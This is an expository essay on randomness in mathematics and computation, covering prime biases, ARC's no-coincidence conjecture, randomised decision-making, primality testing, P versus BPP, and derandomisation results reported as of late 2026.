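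In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed a bias in the odd primes, which leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As we count upwards, the primes with remainder 3 are almost always ahead, whereas one would expect each kind to lead about half the time. Those with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861. The usual explanation is that the even split applies to primes and their powers counted together. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so there must be slightly fewer primes with that remainder.

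Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 outnumber those with remainder 1 about 99.6% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. But the calculation also assumed that the zeros described by the hypothesis have no simple arithmetical relations to each other, which the hypothesis does not imply.

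Learning from examples can also fail. A standard formula, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. According to plusbeauxjours' fact-checking page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the estimate is too high for every x checked up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316. A reasoner who learned from the checked cases would be right to bet that the estimate is too high for the next x, but should not conclude that it is too high for every x.

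### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why people believe unproved statements such as the normality of π. His answer is the principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, and nobody has seen a sign of one.

Whether a coincidence is outrageous depends partly on how many coincidences one could have looked for. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, suggests measuring this by the number of bits needed to specify the coincidence. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should happen by luck and need no explanation. De Morgan's missing sevens were one such coincidence.

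Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes an exact version of the principle. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none would is roughly e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

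One special circuit flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. This is the kind of reason that Gowers's principle requires. The conjecture is that a single polynomial-time program can check such reasons. The program takes a circuit and a string of advice, then accepts or rejects. Every special circuit must have some advice of polynomial length that makes the program accept, and 99% of random circuits must have no such advice.

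The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of keeping the circuit from being special, so the circuit is special with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The checking program must accept every special circuit of this type. If it can't tell them from the rest, it can accept the whole type, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones.

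If the program had to reject every circuit that is not special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, where coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to be different. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows the program to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

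The Alignment Research Center's interest in the conjecture comes from neural networks. A trained network fits its training data far better than a random one would, and the centre hopes that each such success has an explanation that a program can use, even if no person could follow it. The centre might change its research direction if the conjecture is false. It thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit is special purely by chance.

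## When an agent gains by choosing at random

A reasoner who treats the distant digits of π as random knows what odds to accept on them, but this doesn't settle whether the reasoner should ever choose a bet, or any other action, by flipping a coin. According to a standard argument in decision theory, an agent never gains by doing so.

Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) considers a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty junction. A driver who stops loses 1.1 units in time and wear. A driver who goes through loses nothing unless a patrol officer is watching, which has a probability of 0.1 and would mean a fine worth 20 units, so the average loss is 2 units. A driver who tosses a fair coin to decide loses 1.55 units on average, which is worse than stopping.

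In general, if action A has expected utility U(A) and action B has U(B), then choosing A with probability r and B otherwise has expected utility

r × U(A) + (1 − r) × U(B).

This is an average of the two, so it can't exceed the larger one. The same holds for any number of actions, so choosing at random can at most match the best action. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008), a reader called Nominull noted one exception, for worlds that respond to how an agent chooses as well as to what it does.

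Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that once the coin had landed, an agent that did prefer the toss could be left with an action it liked less than the toss. It would then want to toss again.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent has a probability for every relevant state of the world and has worked out the expected utility of each action. Outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it chooses. The agent has all the memory its plan requires. There is only one agent, and it can tell apart the situations in which it wants to act differently. If any of these assumptions fails, choosing at random may help.

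### Choosing without known probabilities

Suppose a program has to predict an unknown sequence of bits, seeing each bit after it has made its prediction. For every deterministic program P that always makes a prediction, there is a sequence on which P is always wrong. To produce it, we repeatedly run P on the bits so far and append the opposite of its prediction. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, and describing it takes only slightly more bits than describing P.

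A predictor that tosses a fair coin is wrong about each bit with probability 1/2, whatever the sequence. On the first 1,000 bits of the sequence built to defeat P, the coin-tossing predictor makes about 500 mistakes, while P makes 1,000. But it also makes about 500 mistakes on the first 1,000 bits of the all-zero sequence 000…, which almost any sensible program would soon learn to predict.

The averaging argument applies here only if the sequences have probabilities. If all sequences of 1,000 bits are equally likely, for example, every predictor, including P, makes 500 mistakes on average.

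*Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* describes a game in which tossing coins gives a player an advantage as well as protection. An opponent picks two different numbers, and a referee tosses a fair coin to decide which one to show the player. The player must say whether that number is the larger, and wants to be right more than half the time even if the opponent knows the player's method.

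No deterministic rule can guarantee this. Such a rule gives the answer "larger" for some numbers and "smaller" for the rest, so among any three numbers, at least two get the same answer. If the opponent picks those two, the player is right only when the referee's coin toss makes that answer correct, which happens half the time.

Instead, the player can choose a function P(x) that always rises with x and stays between 0 and 1, and answer "larger" with probability P(x) on seeing the number x. If the two numbers are a and b, with a below b, the probability of being right is

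P(b)/2 + (1 − P(a))/2 = 1/2 + (P(b) − P(a))/2,

which is always above 1/2. With the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the numbers 0 and 1, it is about 61.6%. An opponent who knows the function can make the edge tiny by picking two huge numbers or two that are very close together, but can't remove it.

The player could get the same result by drawing a random threshold and answering "larger" for every number above it. Each threshold gives a deterministic rule, which is always right if the threshold falls between the two numbers and right half the time otherwise. A player who knew how likely the opponent was to pick each pair could choose the best threshold in advance and would not need to draw one at random.

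Some decision theorists allow an agent to have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and to choose the action whose expected utility is highest in the worst case. Zollman applies this rule to a traveller choosing between a flight with a short layover and one with a long layover. The traveller knows only that the probability of a delay that would ruin the short connection is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 without such a delay and 0 with one, and the long trip is worth 0.3 without such a delay and 0.8 with one.

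| | Expected utility at 20% | Expected utility at 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short layover | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long layover | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

By this rule, tossing the coin is the best choice. But suppose a friend tosses it, books the short layover and tells the traveller. The worst case is now 0.30, and the traveller wishes they had booked the long layover. They would have preferred not to know what they were going to do. Zollman thinks that most attempts to justify randomising lead to this kind of difficulty.

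### Opponents who anticipate the choice

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who thinks the opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than the other moves should always play paper. The averaging argument applies as long as the player's way of choosing doesn't affect what the opponent does. It fails if the opponent learns the player's strategy before moving, and the player then does best to move at random.

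In Death in Damascus, an agent must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, and Death will be waiting wherever a near-perfect predictor expects the agent to go. Either choice is fatal if the agent makes it predictably. If the predictor can foresee that the agent will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing raises the chance of survival to 1/2. Zollman notes that the agent's own uncertainty about its destination doesn't help, since it could do just as well by choosing Aleppo outright if it could hide that choice from the predictor.

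Zollman also describes a simplified poker game that Bellman and Blackwell analysed in 1949. In this game, a player can be unpredictable without flipping a coin. Each player puts $1 in the pot and gets a card with a number between 0 and 1. The responder's card is face up, and only the bettor can see the bettor's card. The bettor may then bet $2, in which case the responder can fold or pay $2 to compare cards.

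Suppose the responder's card is 0.6. The bettor has the higher card in 40% of deals and should always bet on it. The bettor should also bluff with a losing card in another 20% of deals. One bet in three is then a bluff, so a responder who pays to compare cards has a 1/3 chance of gaining $4 and a 2/3 chance of losing $2. These average to zero, so the responder does equally well by paying or folding.

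The bettor could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, or could bluff with every card below 0.2. The second rule is deterministic, but it works even if the responder knows it, because the dealer's shuffle has made the card random and the responder can't see it.

### The dispute over randomised algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 against the common view that some algorithms simply work better with random choices. *Worse Than Random* gives the example of a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Trying combinations at random is better, and takes 160,000 attempts on average. But anyone who knows that a failed combination will fail again can try each one once, in order, which takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000.

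Yudkowsky concluded that if randomness improves an algorithm, some part of the algorithm must have been doing worse than random, and whoever knows this can usually write a better deterministic version. The principle has exceptions when the algorithm faces an adversary or when using that knowledge would take too much computation.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, which Yudkowsky posted the next day, examines an apparent counterexample. An algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. In every round the algorithm follows the side with more total weight and then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong.

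Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m. Therefore

(1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log2 n).

The randomised version picks each side with a probability proportional to its weight. If a fraction F of the weight is wrong in some round, the probability of a mistake is F, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − F/2, which is at most e^(−F/2). The expected number of mistakes, M, is the sum of F over all rounds, so the final weight is at most n × e^(−M/2). Comparing this with (1/2)^m gives

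M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 33 mistakes and the randomised version at most 19.4 on average.

Yudkowsky pointed out that both versions see the same data and update the weights in the same way, so the randomised version learns nothing extra. The deterministic bound allows for data where slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong side each time the algorithm makes a mistake. Someone choosing such data would have to predict the algorithm perfectly. If they could also see the coin flips in advance, the randomised version's better bound would no longer hold.

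Yudkowsky expected the deterministic version to do better on ordinary data. If 70% of the cards in a well-shuffled pack are blue, always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, but randomly guessing blue 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A commenter who simulated independent experts found that the randomised version did worse on average and both versions did far better than their bounds.

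Yudkowsky also objected that a smaller upper bound on one algorithm's mistakes doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than another, because someone might later prove a better bound for the other. But in the worst case, the deterministic algorithm does make more mistakes than the randomised one makes on average. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. For any deterministic way of combining them, we can construct a sequence of 1,000 bits that it always predicts wrongly, as we did for P. One of the experts is wrong about at most 500 of those bits. So no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, while the randomised version guarantees an average of at most 1.39m + 1.39.

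The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that coins never help on average if the distribution of inputs is fixed, but argued that they can help in the worst case. Suppose that exactly a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and a program has to find out which half. If the string has 1,000 bits, a deterministic program may have to look at 251, because the first 250 it looks at could all be 0s. A program that looks at random places finds a 1 with probability 1/4 each time, and a single 1 shows which half they are all in. It therefore needs four looks on average, whatever the string.

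Aaronson offered this example, in which both programs' answers are certain to be correct, after critics complained that an earlier one compared a certain answer with a merely likely one. Another commenter noticed that a deterministic program that alternates between the two halves is equally fast on average over all such strings, as the averaging argument implies. Aaronson studied the worst case because programmers seldom know which inputs to expect.

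Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but wanted people to stop saying "in the worst case" and say openly that they were assuming a superintelligent adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson accepted that computer scientists typically assume such an adversary, though not because they believe it exists. By then the two men disagreed mainly about how often the assumption is useful.

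Steinhardt's *The Power of Noise* (2014) accepts the averaging argument but sides with Aaronson, and concludes that people should not always reason from a single probability distribution. Someone who writes a piece of software for others to use, for instance, can't require its inputs to occur with particular frequencies. (Steinhardt also discusses whether coins save computing time, the question of P versus BPP.)

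Another of Steinhardt's examples has two decision-makers. A seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can still trade if the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object. On average the seller gives up $400 in value and the buyer receives $500, so each gains $50. The averaging argument still applies to each of them separately, since the seller would rather take the money and keep the object, and the buyer would rather be sure of getting it for $450. But neither would agree to the other's preferred outcome, so they compromise by flipping a coin.

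Steinhardt also defends randomised trials. If researchers assign people to a job training programme by coin toss, the two groups are unlikely to differ systematically in a way nobody thought of. Icard gives the usual reply that choosing the groups deliberately can work better. Suppose two of a trial's four participants have a particular trait, and the experimenter is certain that no other trait matters. Each group should then get one of them, but a random split into pairs puts both in the same group in two of the six possible cases. Randomising is therefore more useful when researchers don't know what matters, or when they have to convince someone who suspects them of rigging the groups.

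### Copies and forgetful drivers

A coin can also help when there is no opponent and nothing is unknown. A commenter on *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness* imagines making two copies of a person and asking each for a bit. If the bits differ, the person wins a million dollars. Two copies that follow the same deterministic program in the same situation always give the same bit, so they never win. If each tosses its own fair coin, they win with probability 50%. This is the best they can do, because if each copy outputs 1 with probability p, their bits differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2.

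The averaging argument applies only when a single toss chooses one program for both copies. Every deterministic program wins 0% of the time, so any mixture chosen this way does too. If each copy tosses its own coin, one can output 0 and the other 1, which is impossible when both run the same deterministic program.

The absent-minded driver, a puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), has the same structure with only one person. The driver's home is at the second of two exits that look the same, and on reaching an exit the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver exits with probability p each time, the expected value is

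4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 4/3. (Zollman makes getting home worth 3, which changes the best probability to 1/4.)

Zollman reports a worry that the driver won't want to follow this plan on the road. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the exit ahead is the second one with probability 2/5. Exiting for certain is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than the plan's value of 4/3 at the start. But the plan is now worth 1.6 too. It is worth 4/3 at the first exit and 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the second, so the weighted average is 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6. If the driver takes their behaviour at the other exit as given, they therefore have no reason to abandon the plan.

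McAllister replied in the same discussion that such cases do not show that randomness has any power, because a coin is an extra input. The driver receives some signal, knows that a third of the possible signals belong to a certain set, and follows a deterministic rule: exit when the signal is in that set. A driver without a coin does worse because they lack this input and so know less.

This is a fair description of the program, but the driver can't learn from the signal which exit is ahead. The signal helps because it can differ between the two exits. An input that reliably differed would help more. If the two copies had serial numbers, they could win every time, and a driver with a trip meter could always get home. When no such input is available, a coin is still useful, though it helps less.

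### Limited memory

One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts compared randomness to poison, which can benefit people only if they give it to others. Someone replied in a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random*, that the past and future selves of a person with imperfect memory count as others. Icard shows with a general argument that coin flips can help an agent that is ideal except for its limited memory.

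Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely, and a machine must guess which after every toss. The machine has only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic machine guesses 99% until it sees a tail and then guesses 90% forever. After 100 tosses it is right about 68% of the time, because a 99% coin has only a 37% chance of producing no tails by then. After 200 tosses this falls to 57%, and by 500 tosses the machine does hardly better than chance.

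Hellman and Cover showed in 1970 that a random step improves this. The new machine also switches to guessing 90% when it sees a tail, but each time it then sees a head, it has a probability of about 0.03 of returning to guessing 99%. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77% of the time, however long it runs.

Choosing a deterministic two-state machine at random would not achieve this, because after 500 tosses they all perform close to chance, and so does their average. A deterministic machine could wait for a fixed number of heads before changing its guess back, but it would need more than two states to count them. Even a designer who knew all the probabilities and had unlimited time to think would therefore give a two-state machine a source of randomness.

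The stop sign is another example. Suppose the driver will meet 35 signs and that stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total, because brake wear makes each stop cost more than the last. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive past three, at an average cost of about 27.1. But a driver who can't remember what they did at earlier signs can't carry out this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs about 71. Driving past each sign with probability 0.1 costs 27.4 on average, almost as little as the best plan.

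Randomness can also save memory when counting. Icard imagines a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited during the year but can't store a list of them. The owner can use a randomly chosen function that gives each person a fixed number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far, which repeat visits don't change. With 999 different customers, the smallest number is 1/1,000 on average, so one divided by it gives a rough estimate. Icard cites a proof that no deterministic method with so little memory comes close to the right answer for every possible series of visits.

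Animals may make similar use of randomness. In an experiment by Machado (1993), pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of one peck, they learned to alternate. For sequences of two, they learned the pattern left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the shortest pattern that produces them all equally often has eight pecks, and no pigeon learned it. Almost all instead pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing.

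### When the best action is too hard to compute

An agent may know all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what to do. Suppose there is a prize behind the left door if digit 10^100 of π is even and behind the right door if it is odd. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, the left door, the right door and a coin toss all seem equally good to it. If it gives "even" a probability of 0.51, the left door seems better than a coin toss. The averaging argument works the same way for logical uncertainty as for any other kind.

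It does assume that the agent already has probabilities, which take time to work out. Icard argues that an agent who has run out of time should take the best option it has found so far, and that this may be to choose at random. A footballer taking a penalty can't work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but can have an even chance of avoiding the dive by choosing a side at random. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that every randomised method has a deterministic alternative that gives better results but takes more thought. Even if he was right, choosing at random may be worthwhile because it takes less thought.

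An arbitrary choice, such as always taking the left door, saves just as much thought. It is as good as a coin unless someone has set the problem with the agent in mind. Suppose that an opponent can calculate more digits of π than the agent can, and chooses which digit decides where the prize is. If the opponent knows that the agent goes left when unsure, they can choose a place that holds an odd digit. They can do this every time, and the agent will always lose, although about half of the digits are even. Tossing a coin gives the agent a 50% chance whichever digit the opponent chooses. (An agent that tries to outguess the opponent instead has to predict its own choice, which brings other difficulties.)

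A pseudorandom choice protects an agent only from opponents who can't reproduce it. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors generates moves from a secret 40-bit seed, and the opponent knows the generator. After 40 rounds, almost certainly only the right seed fits all the player's moves. An opponent who can test a billion seeds a second can check all 1.1 trillion or so in about 18 minutes, find the right one, and then win every round.

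With a 128-bit seed, the same search would take about 10^22 years. If the generator is good and the opponent has no faster method, the player is as safe as with real coins. But if P = NP, there would be an efficient way to find the seed.

The digits of π would be a worse choice, because an opponent who knows the rule and has as much computing power as the player can calculate them too. They might still work well against an opponent who can't calculate them fast enough.

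In a comment on *The Power of Noise*, one reader asked whether, without an intelligent adversary, good pseudorandom bits ever fail where truly random ones would work. A 0 has the same effect on an algorithm wherever it came from. The reader acknowledged that researchers might want true randomness because their results could be accidentally correlated with those of another study that used a similar generator.

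In the game with two copies, nobody is trying to predict the players, but if both copies run the same generator from the same seed, they output the same bit and never win, however good the generator is. The absent-minded driver has a similar problem. A pseudorandom generator has to store its current state, and if that state is kept in the driver's memory, which is the same at both exits, the generator will give the same answer at both. The driver needs something outside their own head that can change between the exits, such as a coin or the second hand of a clock.

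## Coin flips that save computation

The majority vote that replaces a coin in the 1956 theorem can be very slow. A program that flips n coins has 2^n possible runs, and taking the vote may require more than half of them. At a billion runs a second, doing them all takes about a second for 30 flips, 13 days for 50 flips and 40 trillion years for 100 flips. The machine with the coin makes only one run. Unless there is a faster way to replace them, coins could therefore save a great deal of time, even though they don't let a machine compute any new functions.

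### Testing for primes

Suppose we want to know whether a 1,000-bit number N is prime. Dividing it by every number up to its square root could take about 10^150 divisions. A test that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s uses random numbers instead.

The test relies on two facts about remainders on division by a prime N. For any a from 1 to N − 1, the remainder of a^(N−1) is 1, and the only remainders whose squares have remainder 1 are 1 and N − 1. To test whether a number N is prime, we write N − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, pick a at random, and square a^d repeatedly until we reach a^((N−1)/2). If N is prime, either a^d has remainder 1 or one of the values, including a^d itself, has remainder N − 1. If neither happens, N is certainly not prime.

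For N = 91, which is 7 × 13, N − 1 is 2 × 45, so the only value to check is a^45. For a = 2 the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors. But for a = 10, 91 passes, because 10^3 is one less than 11 × 91 and therefore has remainder 90, as does 10^45. In total, 91 passes for 18 of the 90 possible values of a.

Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the values let any odd composite number through. After k independent rounds, the probability that a composite number has passed them all is therefore at most 4^(−k), which is less than one in a million for k = 10 and about 10^(−30) for k = 50. Fifty rounds on a 1,000-bit number take about 75,000 multiplications. (The bound is the chance that a given composite number passes. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested.)

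In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic primality test that is always right and takes polynomial time. It starts from the fact that N is prime exactly when N divides all the coefficients of (x + 1)^N except the first and last. For N = 5 the middle coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all divisible by 5. For N = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. When N is large there are too many coefficients to write out, so the test compares shorter polynomials that preserve enough of the information. Even improved versions take roughly n^6 steps for an n-bit number, while a round of the random test takes about n^3. Ignoring constant factors, 50 rounds of the random test on a 1,000-bit number are about 20 million times faster than the deterministic test.

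Miller's original version used no coins. It tried small values of a in order, and Eric Bach later showed that those up to 2(ln N)² are enough if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. For a 1,000-bit number, that means about 961,000 values. This test is faster than the 2002 test but still takes about 19,000 times as long as 50 random rounds.

### P and BPP

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an ordinary program can answer in polynomial time. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program with coin flips can answer in polynomial time, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on each input. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because we can run the program repeatedly and take the majority answer. After 500 runs, the probability that the majority is wrong is below one in a trillion.

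The probability of a correct answer must stay a fixed distance above 1/2. Suppose a program picks random values for the 100 variables of a logical formula. It answers "yes" if they make the formula true, and otherwise answers by coin flip. If exactly one combination of values makes the formula true, the program answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 2^(−101). If none does, the probability is exactly 1/2. Telling these cases apart would take roughly 2^200 runs, far more work than trying all 2^100 combinations.

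Every question in P is also in BPP. If the two classes are equal, coin flips can speed up the answer to a yes-or-no question by at most a polynomial factor. This is compatible with the 20-million-fold saving in primality testing, because n^6 and n^3 are both polynomials.

P and BPP would be equal if P = NP. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the formula behind Clemens Lautemann's proof. Suppose a program uses 400 flips and is wrong with probability at most 2^(−20). We can combine a string of flips y with a fixed string z by switching each digit of y between 0 and 1 wherever z has a 1. If the right answer is "yes", there are 400 strings z such that, for every y, at least one combination makes the program answer "yes". Choosing them at random nearly always works, because all 400 fail for a particular y with probability at most 2^(−8000), and there are only 2^400 possible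 y. If the right answer is "no", then for any 400 strings z, fewer than 0.04% of the possible y have a combination that makes the program answer "yes".

The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when there are 400 strings that work for every y. If P = NP, a program can check in polynomial time whether 400 given strings work for every y, and can then decide in polynomial time whether such strings exist.

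### Hard functions in place of coins

Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to be different, so they look for another route to P = BPP. The usual one replaces long strings of coin flips with the outputs of a pseudorandom generator. Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues, in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms*, define such a generator as a function G that turns a seed of d bits into m bits. It fools a test D with error ε if

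|probability that D accepts G's output − probability that D accepts m coin flips| ≤ ε.

Once we fix the input to a probabilistic program, the program is a test of its coin flips. If the program is right with probability 2/3 and G fools it with error 0.1, then it is right on G's output for more than 56% of seeds. An ordinary program can therefore run it on G's output for all 2^d seeds and take the majority answer. If d is a constant C times log m, there are m^C seeds, so this takes polynomial time.

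In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed how to build such a generator from a hard function. They assumed that a program can compute some function f in at most 2^(O(n)) steps on n-bit inputs, but that no circuit with fewer than 2^(βn) gates can compute it, for some constant β above zero. Ruling out small circuits is harder than ruling out fast programs, because each input length can have its own circuit with useful facts built in.

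A small circuit might still compute f correctly on most inputs, so Impagliazzo and Wigderson first convert f into a new function that no small circuit can compute correctly on much more than half of all inputs. They then apply this function to many overlapping parts of the seed, following an earlier design by Noam Nisan and Wigderson.

In a toy example, a 9-bit seed fills a 3 × 3 grid. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (which wrap around at the edges) give 12 sets of three cells, and any two sets share at most one cell. Applying the function to the bits in each set turns 9 bits into 12. Larger grids and sets expand the seed much more.

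Suppose a fast test could distinguish 1,000 of these output bits from coin flips, accepting one kind of string 10 percentage points more often than the other. Replacing the output bits with real coin flips one at a time would change the probability of acceptance by 10 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement would change it by 0.01 percentage points or more. One could then build a circuit that correctly guesses that bit from its neighbours slightly more than half the time. Because the sets overlap so little, short tables can supply the neighbouring bits. The result would be a small circuit that guesses the hard function better than the assumption allows.

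The seed determines every output bit, so uncertainty about a deterministic computation replaces the coin flips. In derandomization, which works by trying every seed, the generator can be slower than the programs it fools. But cryptographic generators must resist opponents who have far more time than it takes to run the generator.

The saving over 2^m is enormous, but the method can still be impractical. Doron and colleagues give C as about 8 for the most efficient construction known from the 1997 assumption. For 1,000 random bits, that means 10^24 seeds. Some researchers have achieved C = 1.01 under stronger assumptions, which would mean about 1,070 seeds.

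Much of the loss comes from replacing the bits one at a time. Doron and colleagues avoid some of it for algorithms they call insensitive, meaning that changing one random bit in a successful string of flips usually leaves it successful. One such algorithm looks for a path through a given number of points in a network by colouring the points at random. If a colouring reveals a path of 5 points in a network of 1,000, recolouring a random point disturbs that path with probability at most 1/200. Their short seeds do not yet apply to this algorithm, because they also require an algorithm that almost never fails.

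### The position in December 2026

Nobody had announced a proof that P = BPP by early December 2026, but researchers had settled several related questions that year. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, described a result by Chatterjee, Ghosh and three co-authors about pairing off n men and n women when each is willing to date only some of the others. With enough processors working in parallel, an algorithm that flips coins was long known to check very quickly whether everyone can have a partner. It fills a table with random numbers for the willing couples and zeros for the rest, then calculates the table's determinant, which adds and subtracts one product for each complete pairing. If no complete pairing exists, the determinant is always 0. If one does exist, then with 100 men, 100 women and random numbers from 1 to 10,000, the determinant is 0 at most 1% of the time. Chatterjee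 and colleagues showed that a parallel algorithm can solve the problem without coins in time polynomial in log n.

In October OpenAI proved that coins do not enlarge the class of yes-or-no questions that programs can answer with very little memory. These programs can store only a few numbers about as large as the length of the input. With coins, such a program can explore a maze by wandering at random, storing only its current position and the number of steps it has taken. Omer Reingold had shown in 2004 how to explore mazes without coins, and the new theorem covers every problem of this kind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it "one of the great derandomization conjectures short of P=BPP". The theorem doesn't settle whether P=BPP, because a polynomial-time program can use much more memory. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of the results OpenAI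 released the same day brought P versus NP any closer.

Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The hypothesis said that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

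2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. It also counts the combinations of values that make the formula true, so it gives the exact probability that n coin flips would do so, without trying all 2^n outcomes. The improvement appears only for enormous formulas. Even with a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97, before multiplying by an unstated constant.

This refutation is a warning about hardness assumptions, but it doesn't refute the one Impagliazzo and Wigderson made, because their function f may take exponential time and could be much harder than 3-SAT. Doron and colleagues cited a strong form of the hypothesis as evidence that a certain slowdown is nearly unavoidable when a problem about polynomials is solved without coin flips. The new algorithm refutes that form too, so it no longer supports their claim.

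Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November established another kind of hardness, that of computing the permanent, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. According to Computational Complexity, circuits built from addition and multiplication need at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates to compute the permanent of an n × n table, which is more than any polynomial in n. By an earlier theorem of Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo, a bound of this kind lets a deterministic program test whether two algebraic expressions of modest degree are identical in less than exponential time. A program that flips coins can do this in polynomial time by comparing their values at random points.

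For one famous problem, coin flips are no longer needed even for speed. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. A randomized algorithm from 1995 finds one in linear time, which is time proportional to the size of the map. Aaronson reported in November that Khanna, Putterman and Song had found a deterministic linear-time algorithm, and that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A general way to remove coin flips is to run the 1995 algorithm on every seed of a generator, but this would take roughly quadratic time even with the short seeds that Doron and colleagues derive. A method designed for one problem can therefore be much faster than a general one.

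### Almost always and always

The comparison between P and BPP can seem unfair because the probabilistic program may make mistakes, while the deterministic one has to be right on every input. One could instead allow the deterministic program to be wrong on a few inputs, provided they are unlikely to come up.

That requires a probability distribution over inputs, and Steinhardt argues in *The Power of Noise* that the obvious one, in which all inputs of a given length are equally likely, is a poor choice. Under that distribution, an addition program whose only error is 1 + 1 = 3 would count as good enough.

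Someone might prefer the distribution behind Solomonoff induction, which gives an input printed by a k-bit program a probability of at least about 2^(−k). Steinhardt argues that under this distribution, being almost always right amounts to always being right. Suppose a correct program has L bits and the program being tested has M bits. If the tested program is ever wrong, we can find a mistake by running both programs on every input in turn and printing the first input on which they disagree. A program of L + M + c bits can do this search, where c is a small constant, so the input it prints has a probability of at least about 2^(−(L+M+c)). If the tested program's total probability of error is smaller than this, it makes no mistakes. The argument uses only the correct program's length, so that program can be as slow as we like.

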